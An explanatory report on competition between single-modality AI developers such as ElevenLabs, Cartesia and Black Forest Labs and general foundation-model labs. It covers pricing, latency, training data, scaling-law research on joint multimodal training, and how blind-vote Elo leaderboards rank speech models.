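# Competition between single-modality AI specialists and general foundation-model labs

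## Specialist developers, general labs and what they compete over

A modality is a kind of data that an AI model takes in or produces, such as text, speech, images, video or music. Some AI companies began by building models for just one modality, including ElevenLabs for synthetic speech, Midjourney for images and Suno for songs. They compete with much larger companies, such as OpenAI and Google, whose main models write, program and answer questions, and which also offer speech, images and sometimes video. How long the smaller companies can keep competing is uncertain, and it matters to more people than their investors, because their products can copy a real person's voice or show an event that never happened, and a company under heavy competitive pressure may spend less on preventing misuse.

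A specialist is a company that trains its own models and whose business began in one modality. A general lab is a company whose main AI product is a broad foundation model and which also offers other modalities. (A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses; OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are familiar examples.)

Some developers release models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output) and run it on their own machines. Aggregators sell access to many developers' models through one product or interface, so customers can switch models without signing a new contract.

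A common type of speech model takes text as input, often with a short recording of the voice to imitate, and predicts a sequence of audio tokens one at a time. Each token encodes a short slice of sound, and a decoder converts the tokens into a waveform. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an Inworld model that uses 50 tokens for each second of speech, each chosen from 65,536 possible tokens.

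A diffusion image model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, guided at every step by the user's text, until a picture remains. To train the model, the developer adds noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the model until it can predict what to remove. Video and music generators use variants of these two methods.

### The companies

| Company | Type | What it is known for |
|---|---|---|
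| ElevenLabs | Specialist, speech | Expressive text-to-speech, and voice agents that handle calls for businesses |
| Cartesia | Specialist, speech | Very fast speech models for live conversation |
| Inworld | Specialist, speech | Low-priced speech models for consumer apps; began in video games |
| Hume | Specialist, speech | Models that read and express emotion in a voice |
| Midjourney | Specialist, images | A subscription image generator |
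| Black Forest Labs | Specialist, images | The FLUX image models, several of them with open weights |
| Runway | Specialist, video | Tools for generating and editing video |
| Suno | Specialist, music | Complete songs, vocals included, from a written description |
| Udio | Specialist, music | Song generation, in direct competition with Suno |
| OpenAI | General lab | GPT models and ChatGPT; also images and speech, and until it closed Sora, a video app |
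| Google | General lab | Gemini; also images, video, speech and music |
| Meta | General lab | AI models and assistants inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Alibaba | General lab | The Qwen models; also images, video and speech |
| xAI | General lab | The Grok chatbot; also images and video |

The specialists are much smaller than the general labs. Black Forest Labs had about 100 staff in October 2026, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay for a speech or image model with income from search, advertising or retail, so the model does not need to earn a profit by itself.

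Specialists and general labs are also each other's customers. A voice agent needs a language model to work out what to say, and ElevenLabs mostly relies on outside models for this. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, describes the company's problem as surviving the companies whose models it pays to use. General labs use specialists' models too. Move the Needle lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies that build on Black Forest Labs' models, and FLUX gained much of its early fame through xAI's Grok.

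### What they compete over

Most buyers put output quality first. In *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, ElevenLabs' co-founder and chief executive said his customers care about quality, latency (delay) and reliability under heavy use. He said the other two don't matter without quality, though the quality needed differs between an audiobook and a telephone agent.

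Companies advertise quality by citing rankings, especially those of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that has people compare outputs blind. In February, Inworld AI (2026) announced that its speech model ranked first. In September, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) claimed the same position for ElevenLabs in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, and said about 75% of listeners preferred the new model to competing ones in blind tests. Both claims can be true because they were made seven months apart, and together they suggest that a lead may not last long.

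Speed matters most in live conversation, where a half-second pause sounds like hesitation. The usual measure is time to first audio, the delay between sending text to a speech model and hearing the first sound. Inworld AI reports delays below 250 milliseconds for its larger TTS-1.5 model and below 130 for the smaller one in nine out of ten requests. Karan Goel, in *Series A and the future of voice AI*, put the latency of Cartesia's Sonic 2.0 at 90 milliseconds, and AWS's *Cartesia Sonic 3 text-to-speech model is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026) gives a latency below 100 milliseconds for Sonic 3. These figures come from sellers, who do not all define the delay in the same way, so they can't be used to rank the models.

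Price competition is linked to speed, because a model that needs less computation tends to be both faster and cheaper to run. In June 2026, Inworld AI's *Inworld Cuts Prices to Take Down the Biggest Wall in Consumer AI* announced price cuts of more than 50% for most developers across its platform. The starting price for the smaller TTS-1.5 model, about $5 per million characters, was the same as in February, so either the savings came from other charges or the price had risen in between. The company argued that consumer apps depend on subscriptions of $5 to $10 a month and cannot afford what businesses pay.

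Image developers can also lower the price by letting customers supply the hardware. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, a 5.6-billion-parameter model. Move the Needle reports that some versions run on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. A second, "distilled" version saves time by generating images in fewer steps.

General labs have their clearest advantage in access to customers. They already have a chatbot, search engine or social network with a very large audience, and they can add voice or image features to it. A specialist has to reach customers through another company's product. Black Forest Labs, for example, says its models made more than 51 million images on Envato, a marketplace for design material, roughly a quarter of the images generated there.

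Speech specialists rely heavily on cloud companies' catalogues to reach customers. Amazon offers Cartesia's Sonic 3 to its cloud customers, and Microsoft's Azure catalogue includes *Inworld TTS 1.5 Mini*. Tencent Cloud (2026) announced in June that developers could select Inworld's voices directly in its console for live audio and video. All three cloud companies also sell their own speech technology, so the specialists are reaching these customers through competitors.

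The alternative is to sell directly to businesses, and ElevenLabs has gone furthest in doing so. ElevenLabs (2026) reported that 55% of its revenue came from enterprise customers. It hired Ashley Kramer, who had most recently led enterprise sales at OpenAI, to run that business (ElevenLabs, 2026). Much of the work lies outside the model. Staniszewski told Sequoia that connecting an agent to a client's telephone system and customer records probably takes the most time, and that each new client benefits from the connections built for earlier ones.

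Inworld AI argues that every major platform company is building voice AI for its own platforms and not for outside developers. That is overstated, since OpenAI and Google both sell speech models to developers. But specialists do fear that a rival that controls a device or app can decide whose voice model it uses.

Finally, specialists and general labs compete over training data and the right to use it. Good recordings are scarcer than good text. Staniszewski told Sequoia that high-quality audio often lacks an accurate transcript and almost never comes with notes on the speaker's delivery, such as emotion, emphasis and sighs. ElevenLabs therefore built its own transcription model and employed labellers, whom voice coaches trained and checked.

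Labour can fill that gap, but it cannot settle who owns a recording. Most songs, films, photographs and performances have owners, and record companies sued both Suno and Udio in 2024 over the music in their training data. As a result, permission has become a selling point. *ElevenLabs CEO* (2025), published by a16z, an investor in ElevenLabs, advertises the company's "fully licensed AI music" and a voice marketplace that had paid creators more than $10 million. A large lab can afford a licence more easily than a small one, but it is also a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

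### Two opposed expectations

Many people in the industry expected general models to absorb every specialty as they grew. The idea owes much to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that building human knowledge into a system gives researchers an advantage for a while, but a simpler method that uses far more computation then overtakes theirs.

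Sutton wrote about methods, however, and a specialist company can use a general method too. His lesson implies that specialists will lose only if computation is what limits quality in speech or pictures, and if a model trained on many modalities becomes better at each of them than a model trained on one. If both premises hold, the company with the most computers and the broadest model should win everywhere. Pat Grady of Sequoia recalled in the interview that one school of thought was that ElevenLabs would be "roadkill" for the foundation models.

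Staniszewski expects the opposite, that specialists will keep benefiting from their focus. He rejected the first premise, saying that speech models are smaller than language models, so a company needs less computing power to train a good one, and that progress depends more on model design and data. Fewer researchers had worked on audio than on text or images, and he estimated that there were 50 to 100 great people in the field worldwide, few enough for a small company to hire a meaningful share of them. He also credited the products built around the models, such as dubbing and audiobook tools. He has a stake in this view, though, and a field with few researchers stays small only until larger companies take an interest in it.

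The dispute over the second premise depends partly on how engineers build a voice agent. In 2025, ElevenLabs' agents used one model to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to compose a reply, and a third model to speak it. Specialists can compete in this arrangement because the customer can pick the best voice and pair it with any language model, a choice that disappears when a single model handles all three steps. Staniszewski expected the single model to be quicker and somewhat more expressive but less reliable. He thought no company had yet built one well, and his own company was working on one.

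If general models absorb the specialties, the specialists' leads should shrink with each new generation of general models, and the specialists that survive should be those that found another business. If focus is an advantage, specialists should keep regaining the lead after they lose it, and general labs should find it easier to buy or license the capability than to develop it.

Early evidence is mixed. ElevenLabs has plainly survived. Dina reports that an interviewer put its annualized revenue at about $600 million in July 2026, and that Staniszewski did not dispute the figure. But a company can grow fast in a booming market while its technical lead shrinks.

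Hume's case is mixed evidence on whether general labs can absorb a specialty. In January 2026 Google took a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume's technology and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and roughly seven engineers, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* adds that the group was to work emotional understanding of speech into Google's leading models. Google therefore absorbed part of Hume's specialty, but it did so by hiring people with that expertise rather than by scaling alone. Hume continued under a new chief executive and turned towards selling data, evaluation and training tools to other AI developers.

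### Borderline cases

A company that adapts another company's model is not a specialist, even if it sells only speech or pictures. A design firm that downloads FLUX 3 Image Klein and tunes it on product photographs is a customer of Black Forest Labs, however good its results. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a developer can inherit this way. The speech model it describes takes its text encoder from Google's existing T5Gemma model and its audio tokens from XCodec2, a codec (a component that turns sound into tokens and back) from another research project. Borrowing a published component does not disqualify a company by itself. Inworld's TTS-1 uses the same codec design, and excluding every company that borrows in this way would leave few specialists.

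Some companies are harder to classify because they have expanded beyond a single modality. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on images, video and audio together, and has released a version that predicts robot movements. According to the company's post *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), its chief executive told world leaders in June 2026 that the company develops "world models", which predict how a scene changes over time and in response to actions. Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence* presents robotics alongside the company's video tools. ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* offers music, sound effects, images and video. In *Building the interaction layer for AI*, Murphy (2026) wrote on ElevenLabs' behalf that "we started with voice" and that the work was now expanding. Cartesia always intended to go beyond speech, and in *Announcing Sonic*, Goel (2024)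 set out the aim of handling any modality in real time on any device.

These companies still count as specialists, because the definition depends on where the business began. Several are also aggregators. Inworld offers more than 220 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others at the original price, and Runway sells other labs' models alongside its own through its service for developers.

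## Why a model built for one modality can match a larger general one

One of the two premises behind the case against specialists is that training on many modalities makes a model better at each. Researchers have been testing this since 2023. Specialists seem to have a technical advantage in speech, where small models work well and speed matters. The advantage is weaker for images, and shrinks or disappears when a task requires reasoning or knowledge of the world.

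### Competition for capacity

Joint training (training one model on several modalities at once) makes the modalities share a fixed number of parameters. Training on pictures can make the model worse at speech if the two need different things from those parameters, or better if they have something in common.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured this in more than 250 training runs. They used seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code, and models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They started from a standard formula for a model trained on one kind of data:

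L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen data, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit separately for each modality.

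For a model trained on equal amounts of two modalities, i and j, they proposed:

L(N, Di, Dj) = ½ [L(N, Di) + L(N, Dj)] − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (Di + Dj)^β′

The first part is the average loss of two separate models, each with N parameters and trained on one modality. C is the most the two modalities can help each other through what they have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, which comes from limited parameters and limited data. Their constants, marked with a prime, are specific to the pair of modalities.

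Joint training helps when C is larger than the sum of the last two terms. In a small model those terms are large, so two separate models do better. As the model and its training data grow, the terms shrink while C stays the same, so the joint model eventually overtakes the separate ones. If the two modalities have nothing in common, C is zero, and scale can only narrow the joint model's disadvantage. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the crossing point the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted it at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest crossed it.

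The formula describes the average of the two losses, so a joint model can cross the barrier while its speech gets worse, provided its text improves enough. A speech specialist could therefore still be better at speech. Also, 28 billion parameters is a lot for a model that has to start speaking within a fraction of a second.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on text and images. They compared early fusion, in which one network handles raw image patches and text from the start, with late fusion, in which a separate image encoder comes first. The two performed about equally well with the same amount of computation, though early fusion was slightly better in small models. All these models produced only text, so the results don't show whether a general model generates better images than an image specialist. Some specialisation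 helped even inside a general model. Performance improved with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the experts tended to specialise by modality.

The most direct evidence for the specialists came in October 2026. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, varying the proportions of text, images and audio. They estimated how many parameters a modality can effectively use when it shares the model with others:

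N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

Here h is the modality's share of the training tokens, and c measures how much sharing the model hurts that modality. The fitted values of c were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. A modality with 10% of the training tokens therefore has the effective use of about 66% of the parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. By this formula, an audio-only model with 8 billion parameters has as much effective capacity for audio as a joint model with 43 billion parameters and 10% audio in its training tokens.

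Training on other modalities also makes each audio token less useful, and images have the largest effect relative to their share of the mixture. With 80% text, 10% images and 10% audio, the fitted values imply that the audio data is about 15% less useful than it would be alone. Audio did no measurable harm to the other modalities, so a general lab loses little text or image performance by adding speech to its main model.

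The lab could fix this by training on much more audio, but it would then train on less text. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out the best data mixture for a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, assuming its developer cares equally about all three modalities. That mixture leaves out about a third of the available text and repeats the audio more than five times. A lab whose customers mostly pay for writing and programming is unlikely to use it.

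These constants may not hold for all models. The law predicted eight of nine losses in three further runs to within 2.6%, but the largest model in those runs had 12.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading general model. The constants probably also depend on how the researchers turned sound and pictures into tokens.

Two studies involving Meta researchers are more favourable to joint training, at least for images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, video and captioned images. Adding video did not make the models worse at text, and adding text made them better at generating images. Much of the conflict between text and images came from the model's design. A simple remedy was to give them separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually. This improved image generation and lowered text perplexity, a measure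 of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 15.93 to 15.13.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, tested the same remedy. When all layers were shared, the joint model was worse at both text and images than models trained on only one of them. When it had separate feed-forward layers but shared attention (the part that relates tokens to one another), it was better at both. But that test used deliberately simple data, such as plain coloured backgrounds and words made of one repeated letter. When the researchers paired ordinary text with real photographs, the two competed, and perplexity was slightly worse than in text-only training, by 0.075.

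The timing of joint training matters as well. In another experiment, the researchers kept the total at a trillion tokens and varied how much text they trained the model on before adding images. The later they added images, the worse the model was at generating them and at most kinds of image understanding. General labs that add images to a finished language model therefore lose some quality that they could recover by starting earlier.

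Khandelwal and colleagues found that text interferes with image generation, while both of the other teams found that it helps. One plausible reason is the size and number of the experts. The model in which Tong and colleagues examined specialisation had 256 small experts, most of which came to favour one modality. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 larger ones and saw no such separation. If this explains the difference, part of the penalty is a design problem that a well-funded lab can solve. However, neither Meta study trained on audio, where the penalty was by far the largest. The capacity argument looks good for speech but doubtful for images, and none of these experiments focused on music.

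### Data and users' choices

A specialist can also win with better data. ElevenLabs, for example, can turn its labels for a speaker's delivery into product features. Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe how users of Eleven v4 can insert directions such as "[laughs]" or "[said angrily in French accent]" in the text. A model can learn to follow such directions only if something in its training connects the words to the sound, and ordinary web transcripts leave out sounds such as laughter.

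More computation is a poor substitute for missing recordings. Khandelwal and colleagues measured what a model gains from training on the same data again. For images, the second pass was worth 63% of a pass over new data, and the third only 23%. The value of repeated audio fell a little more slowly, with the third pass worth 43%. Five passes over a small collection did no better than a single pass over one three times as large. A general lab that lacks good audio therefore has to find more of it, whatever its computing budget, and so does a specialist whose collection is excellent but small.

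Specialists can also choose data for one purpose. Tong and colleagues found that attractive stock photographs from Shutterstock improved image generation, while other sources did more for image understanding. The captions in some curated collections differ from ordinary prose, and training on them made the models slightly worse at text. An image company can ignore that decline. But the researchers found that general models can avoid it by learning to describe pictures from one source and to make them from another. A rich company can also buy good photographs.

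Users' choices are harder to buy. Midjourney typically shows four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge or develop. Each choice gives the company three comparisons, because the user preferred one image to each of the other three. A developer can use comparisons like these to train a reward model, which gives every image a score r, using the rule:

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

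If images A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The developer adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people actually made, then trains the generator to produce images that score well. This can teach the generator about composition, or about hands that look slightly wrong, which captions seldom mention. An audiobook producer who generates a sentence four times and keeps the third take gives the developer of a speech model the same kind of information.

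It's hard to say how much a specialist gains from training on its users' choices, because companies keep both the choices and the training results private. General labs' chatbots have far more users, so a specialist's advantage depends on its users choosing more carefully, as professional narrators probably do. The specialist also has to see those choices. When a customer downloads an open-weight FLUX model and runs it on a private machine, Black Forest Labs doesn't learn which pictures the customer kept. A specialist that sells through another company's app may not see its users' choices either.

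Relying on votes also has a risk. People who compare two pictures for a few seconds may favour bright colours and dramatic lighting, and a model trained heavily on their choices can produce the same style for everyone.

### The delay of a voice agent

The caller's experience of a voice agent depends on the entire wait between the end of a question and the start of the answer. For an agent built from separate parts, the wait is roughly:

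delay = end-of-turn detection + speech recognition + language model + speech synthesis + network

End-of-turn detection adds the time the system takes to determine that the caller has finished and isn't just pausing. Recognition can run while the caller is talking, so only the last few words add to the wait. The language model has to write enough for the voice to begin, usually only a phrase. If it writes 100 tokens a second and the voice needs ten tokens to start, this adds 100 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. Synthesis then takes some time to produce the first sound.

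Staniszewski and Dabkowski report a median of about 100 milliseconds for Eleven v4 Turbo's inference (the model's own computation) and about 150 for the time to first speech. They report 262 to 814 milliseconds for competing models. If a voice agent has half a second before its silence sounds like hesitation, the choice of voice model determines how much of that time is left for its other parts.

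| Speech model | Time to first speech | Time left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 Turbo | 150 ms | 350 ms |
| Fastest competitor in ElevenLabs' comparison | 262 ms | 238 ms |
| Slowest competitor in ElevenLabs' comparison | 814 ms | None; already 314 ms late |

ElevenLabs also points out that 100 milliseconds is shorter than the average pause between two people talking. This comparison is flattering because the caller has to wait for the rest of the system too.

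A single speech-to-speech model avoids the hand-offs between these parts. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds. Its earlier chain of three models had averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The old chain was slow by today's standards, so the gap exaggerates what a single model gains. But matching 320 milliseconds with Eleven v4 Turbo as the voice would leave only 170 for end-of-turn detection, recognition, the language model and the network. That is very tight. (The comparison is rough, since one figure is an average for a complete reply and the other a median for one component.)

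A fast specialist voice model can make a chain of separate models quick enough for conversation, though a good single model can probably still be quicker. The chain lets a business choose each part and check or block the text before the caller hears it. But it loses information, because a plain transcript of an angry caller looks much like a transcript of a calm one.

Small models are faster because the processor has to read a model's parameters from memory for every token, and a small model has fewer to read. A speech model that uses 50 tokens per second of audio, as Inworld's TTS-1 does, has 20 milliseconds to produce each token if it is to generate speech in real time. A model with one billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 processor can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it reads those parameters in about 0.6 milliseconds. With 30 billion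 parameters, it takes about 18 milliseconds, nearly all of the 20 available.

Thirty billion parameters was also the size at which Aghajanyan and colleagues' speech-and-text model crossed the competition barrier. In their experiments, joint training began to help at close to the size where live speech becomes difficult to run on a single processor. General labs can work around this limit by splitting the model across several processors, storing the parameters in fewer bits, or using a mixture of experts, which reads only some of the parameters for each token. Some of these methods add cost or complexity, and some also work for small models.

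The constants that Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted for speech imply that, with 100 billion training tokens, increasing a model from 1 billion to 6.7 billion parameters lowers its loss only from about 3.74 to 3.63, though even that small a difference may be audible. Khandelwal and colleagues found that developers with more computation available for audio should use most of it for a bigger model rather than more recordings. Speech specialists may therefore want larger models, which would reduce their speed advantage.

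Cartesia has a different way to save time, a state-space model. Most language models are transformers, which keep a record of every earlier token and consult it each time they produce a new one, so the work grows as the sequence gets longer. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size. In its simplest form:

new summary = A × old summary + B × new input

output = C × new summary

Here, A, B and C are tables of learned numbers, unrelated to the constants in the loss formulas. Each token takes the same amount of computation after ten minutes as after one second. This suits audio because its sequences are long. Three minutes of speech at 50 tokens per second is 9,000 tokens. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so the model may lose an exact detail from much earlier. This matters less for a voice model than for a language model that has to quote a clause from a contract.

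The benefit is smaller for short replies, where a transformer has little history to process. A low delay may also have causes other than the model's design. Cartesia reports a delay of 90 milliseconds for Sonic 2.0, but ElevenLabs comes close with v4 Turbo, and describes v4's design only as "an entirely new architecture". Part of ElevenLabs' speed comes from outside the speech model, because the company tuned v4 Turbo and its agent platform together.

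### Where general knowledge matters more

A fast, focused model is little help when the hard part is understanding the request. Suppose a user asks for a picture of the flag of the country that won the 1998 football World Cup. The image model has to know that France won, and it's unlikely to learn that from captions.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* shows how much training on text helps a model understand and generate images. The researchers kept the visual training data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Every measure of image understanding improved, especially those that required outside knowledge or reading charts and documents. The generated images also matched their prompts better. Some of the gain could have come from more total training, but Tong and colleagues ran a test that kept total training at 100 billion tokens. They trained one model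 entirely on questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of more general data. The models with the general data gave better answers.

An image specialist can respond by attaching a language model, much as a voice agent does. Black Forest Labs did this with FLUX.2, which combines an image generator with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, according to TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models*. The attached model supplies knowledge of the world and of how objects relate in space. Speech developers also reuse language models. T5Gemma-TTS, for example, starts from Google's text encoder. But the added model takes up memory and computing time, which reduces the advantage of being small.

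General models have not always been the best at drawing legible text. *Out of the Black Forest* recounts that the image specialists Ideogram and Black Forest Labs led at it in 2024. Getting letters right depends partly on visual precision, which a specialist can train for. That is enough for a poster that reads "Summer Sale", but for a diagram that explains photosynthesis, the model must also work out what the labels should say and where they belong.

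Conversational editing is probably a harder weakness for a specialist to fix. A user might write, "Go back to the second version, but keep the new lighting." The system has to remember the versions, work out what "the new lighting" refers to and leave everything else alone. If a separate language model turns this into a short instruction for an image generator, details can get lost, as tone does in a voice agent. FLUX.2 reduces this loss by accepting up to ten reference images at once, so it can use earlier versions directly. The task should still be easier for a single model that has processed the entire conversation, including the images. This is inferred from how the systems are designed, and it might prove wrong if the attached language model is good enough.

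### FLUX 3 and the case for joint training

Not all specialists believe in keeping to one modality. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* bases the company's joint model on the theory that images, video and audio record the same events in different ways. The sound of an impact should match the objects that collide, and a heavy object should move as if it is heavy. The press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3* (2026), lists action prediction as a fourth part of the joint training. For robots, the company is building action prediction into FLUX 3 and also using the video model as a base that partners can fine-tune for particular machines.

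An experiment by Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, helps explain when combining modalities should improve a model. They trained models on pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits. Some answers were available from the picture or the recording alone, but one required adding a digit the model saw to a digit it heard. The models learned the addition only from paired examples, in which a picture and a recording belonged together, and they made no progress on it until they had seen roughly 2,900 pairs. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings helped only with the other answers.

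The models were small classifiers, so the number won't apply to a video generator. But the principle suggests that separate collections of photographs and audiobooks would teach a model little about which sound goes with which event. Video with its original soundtrack can teach this because the sounds and pictures are already paired. A developer that makes video with sound therefore has good reason to train on both, while a company that makes voices for telephone calls has much less reason to train on pictures.

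FLUX 3 builds on a training method that Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, call Self-Flow. In ordinary flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, every part of an image gets the same amount of noise. The model can often remove it by looking at neighbouring patches, without learning much about what the image shows. Self-Flow makes that harder:

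1. It adds more noise to some parts of the image than to others.
2. A second copy of the model, which changes more slowly, receives a cleaner version of the same image.
3. The first copy has to remove the noise and also predict the second copy's internal description of the image.

To do this, the first copy has to use the clearer parts to work out what belongs in the noisier ones. Earlier methods got a similar effect by using descriptions from a separate image-recognition model. That worked for images, but most of the outside models made video worse, and the one tested for audio did not clearly help. Self-Flow needs no outside model, so the same method works for all three modalities.

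In single-modality tests, Self-Flow beat ordinary flow matching on images, video and audio. It also did better on all three when the researchers trained one model on them together, even when they weighted the training heavily towards one modality. A joint model with 4 billion parameters rendered text more accurately with Self-Flow than without it, which supports the view that rendering text well depends partly on the training method. The researchers also fine-tuned a joint model on 73,500 recorded robot episodes. In simulation, the Self-Flow version succeeded more often than the ordinary one at complicated tasks, such as opening a drawer and placing something inside, but the two ended up about equal at simple tasks.

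All of these experiments compare one training method with another. The main results don't include a comparison of one joint model with three separate models on the same total budget, which is needed to show that joint training beats specialisation. FLUX 3's results are encouraging but lack the same comparison. In Black Forest Labs' preliminary tests, people preferred its videos to those of Runway's Gen-4.5 in 77% of comparisons, and to those of Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 52%, close to a tie. The company had also greatly increased its data and computing power, so these results can't be attributed to joint training alone.

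Black Forest Labs now wants to add language to the same model. That could make FLUX better at the knowledge and conversation tasks where general labs have an advantage. It would also expose the company, which has a much smaller budget than Google, to the conflict between text and image generation that Khandelwal and colleagues measured.

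## How quality leads are measured and how long they last

Black Forest Labs bases its preference figures for FLUX 3 on blind pairwise votes, the usual way to measure quality in speech, images and video. A person hears or sees two outputs from the same prompt and picks one without knowing which model produced which.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm compares text-to-speech models. The firm plays two clips in random order and at equal loudness. Listeners must hear a minimum portion of each before they vote, and they can't declare a tie. Most votes behind the published ratings come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the US or UK.

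### From votes to scores

The evaluator then fits a score to every model, called an Elo rating, so that the gaps between scores predict the votes as closely as possible. If model A is d points above model B, the predicted chance that a listener prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo rule is also used to train reward models, but on a different scale (one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points). Only gaps between scores on the same board are meaningful, because Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1000 on each board and reports the others relative to it. A score of 1177 on one board may therefore be a better result than 1229 on another.

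In summer 2026, 27 points separated first place from fifth on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. Simba 3.2, from the speech specialist Speechify, had 1229 and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 had 1202. For that gap:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) ≈ 0.54

Listeners would therefore pick the fifth-ranked model 46 times in 100. To convert a preference into a gap, turn the formula round:

d = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

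A 75% preference means three votes for every one against. The logarithm of 3 is about 0.477, so the gap is about 191 points.

The roughly 75% preference that ElevenLabs reports for Eleven v4 therefore implies a lead of about 191 points. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report 65% to 81% for individual pairings, which implies gaps of about 108 to 252 points. On the summer board, 191 points separated first place from roughly 59th, and ElevenLabs' own Multilingual v2, released in August 2023, was only 132 points behind the leader. Taken at face value, the 75% figure puts v4 further ahead of its current rivals than the best model of summer 2026 was ahead of a three-year-old one.

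That is hard to believe as a measure of general quality. More likely, ElevenLabs tested the kind of emotional delivery v4 was built for, while Artificial Analysis also uses customer-service prompts and strings of numbers. The independent board also bans ties, which narrows the gaps between models. If two models sound identical in half of all pairs and one wins 60% of the rest, it gets 55% of the votes.

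Gaps this small can also be due to chance. It takes about 640 direct comparisons to be 95% confident that a 54% preference isn't luck. Simba 3.2 led Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus by only two points, which predicts that listeners would prefer Simba 50.3% of the time. Confirming a lead that small would take more than 100,000 comparisons, and Simba had 1,632 samples. Artificial Analysis publishes a margin of error for each score (16 points either way for Simba) and a range of plausible ranks (third to ninth for fifth-placed Sonic 3.5), but companies' announcements tend to omit them.

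### Speech rankings in 2026

Artificial Analysis now has two main speech leaderboards. The Provider Voice Arena tests each model with up to eight voices that its developer offers to customers. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same professional recordings, so a mediocre model can't rank well just because it has an attractive stock voice. The provider leaderboard is more relevant to a business that wants a ready-made voice for its telephone line, and the controlled one is more relevant to a publisher that wants to clone its own narrator.

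An early snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* shows Inworld leading on provider voices in the spring, with Google close behind. In May, Inworld announced first place for a newer model, according to TechIntelPro's *Inworld Launches Realtime TTS-2 Voice Model with Contextual Empathy* (2026). Alibaba took the lead in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), and was first again in July with another model, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*. A later snapshot of the leaderboard shows Speechify ahead.

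Then three companies claimed first place within six days in September. Google published its results in Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*. A Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, reported Alibaba's result on the day ElevenLabs launched v4.

| Date in 2026 | Model in first place | Type of company | Board | Score | Nearest rival company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Inworld TTS-1.5 Max | Specialist | Provider voices | 1208 | Google, 1204 |
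| 6 May | Inworld TTS-2 preview | Specialist | Provider voices | Not given | Not given |
| 3 June | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-TTS | General lab | Provider voices | 1219 | Google, 1214 |
| July | Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | General lab | Provider voices | 1236 | Speechify, 1234 |
| Later in summer | Speechify Simba 3.2 | Specialist | Provider voices | 1229 | Alibaba, 1227 |
| 23 September | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | General lab | Hume AI's quality index | 0.920 | Cartesia, 0.840 |
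| 23 September | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | General lab | Voice Arena, English | 1087 | Cartesia, 1068 |
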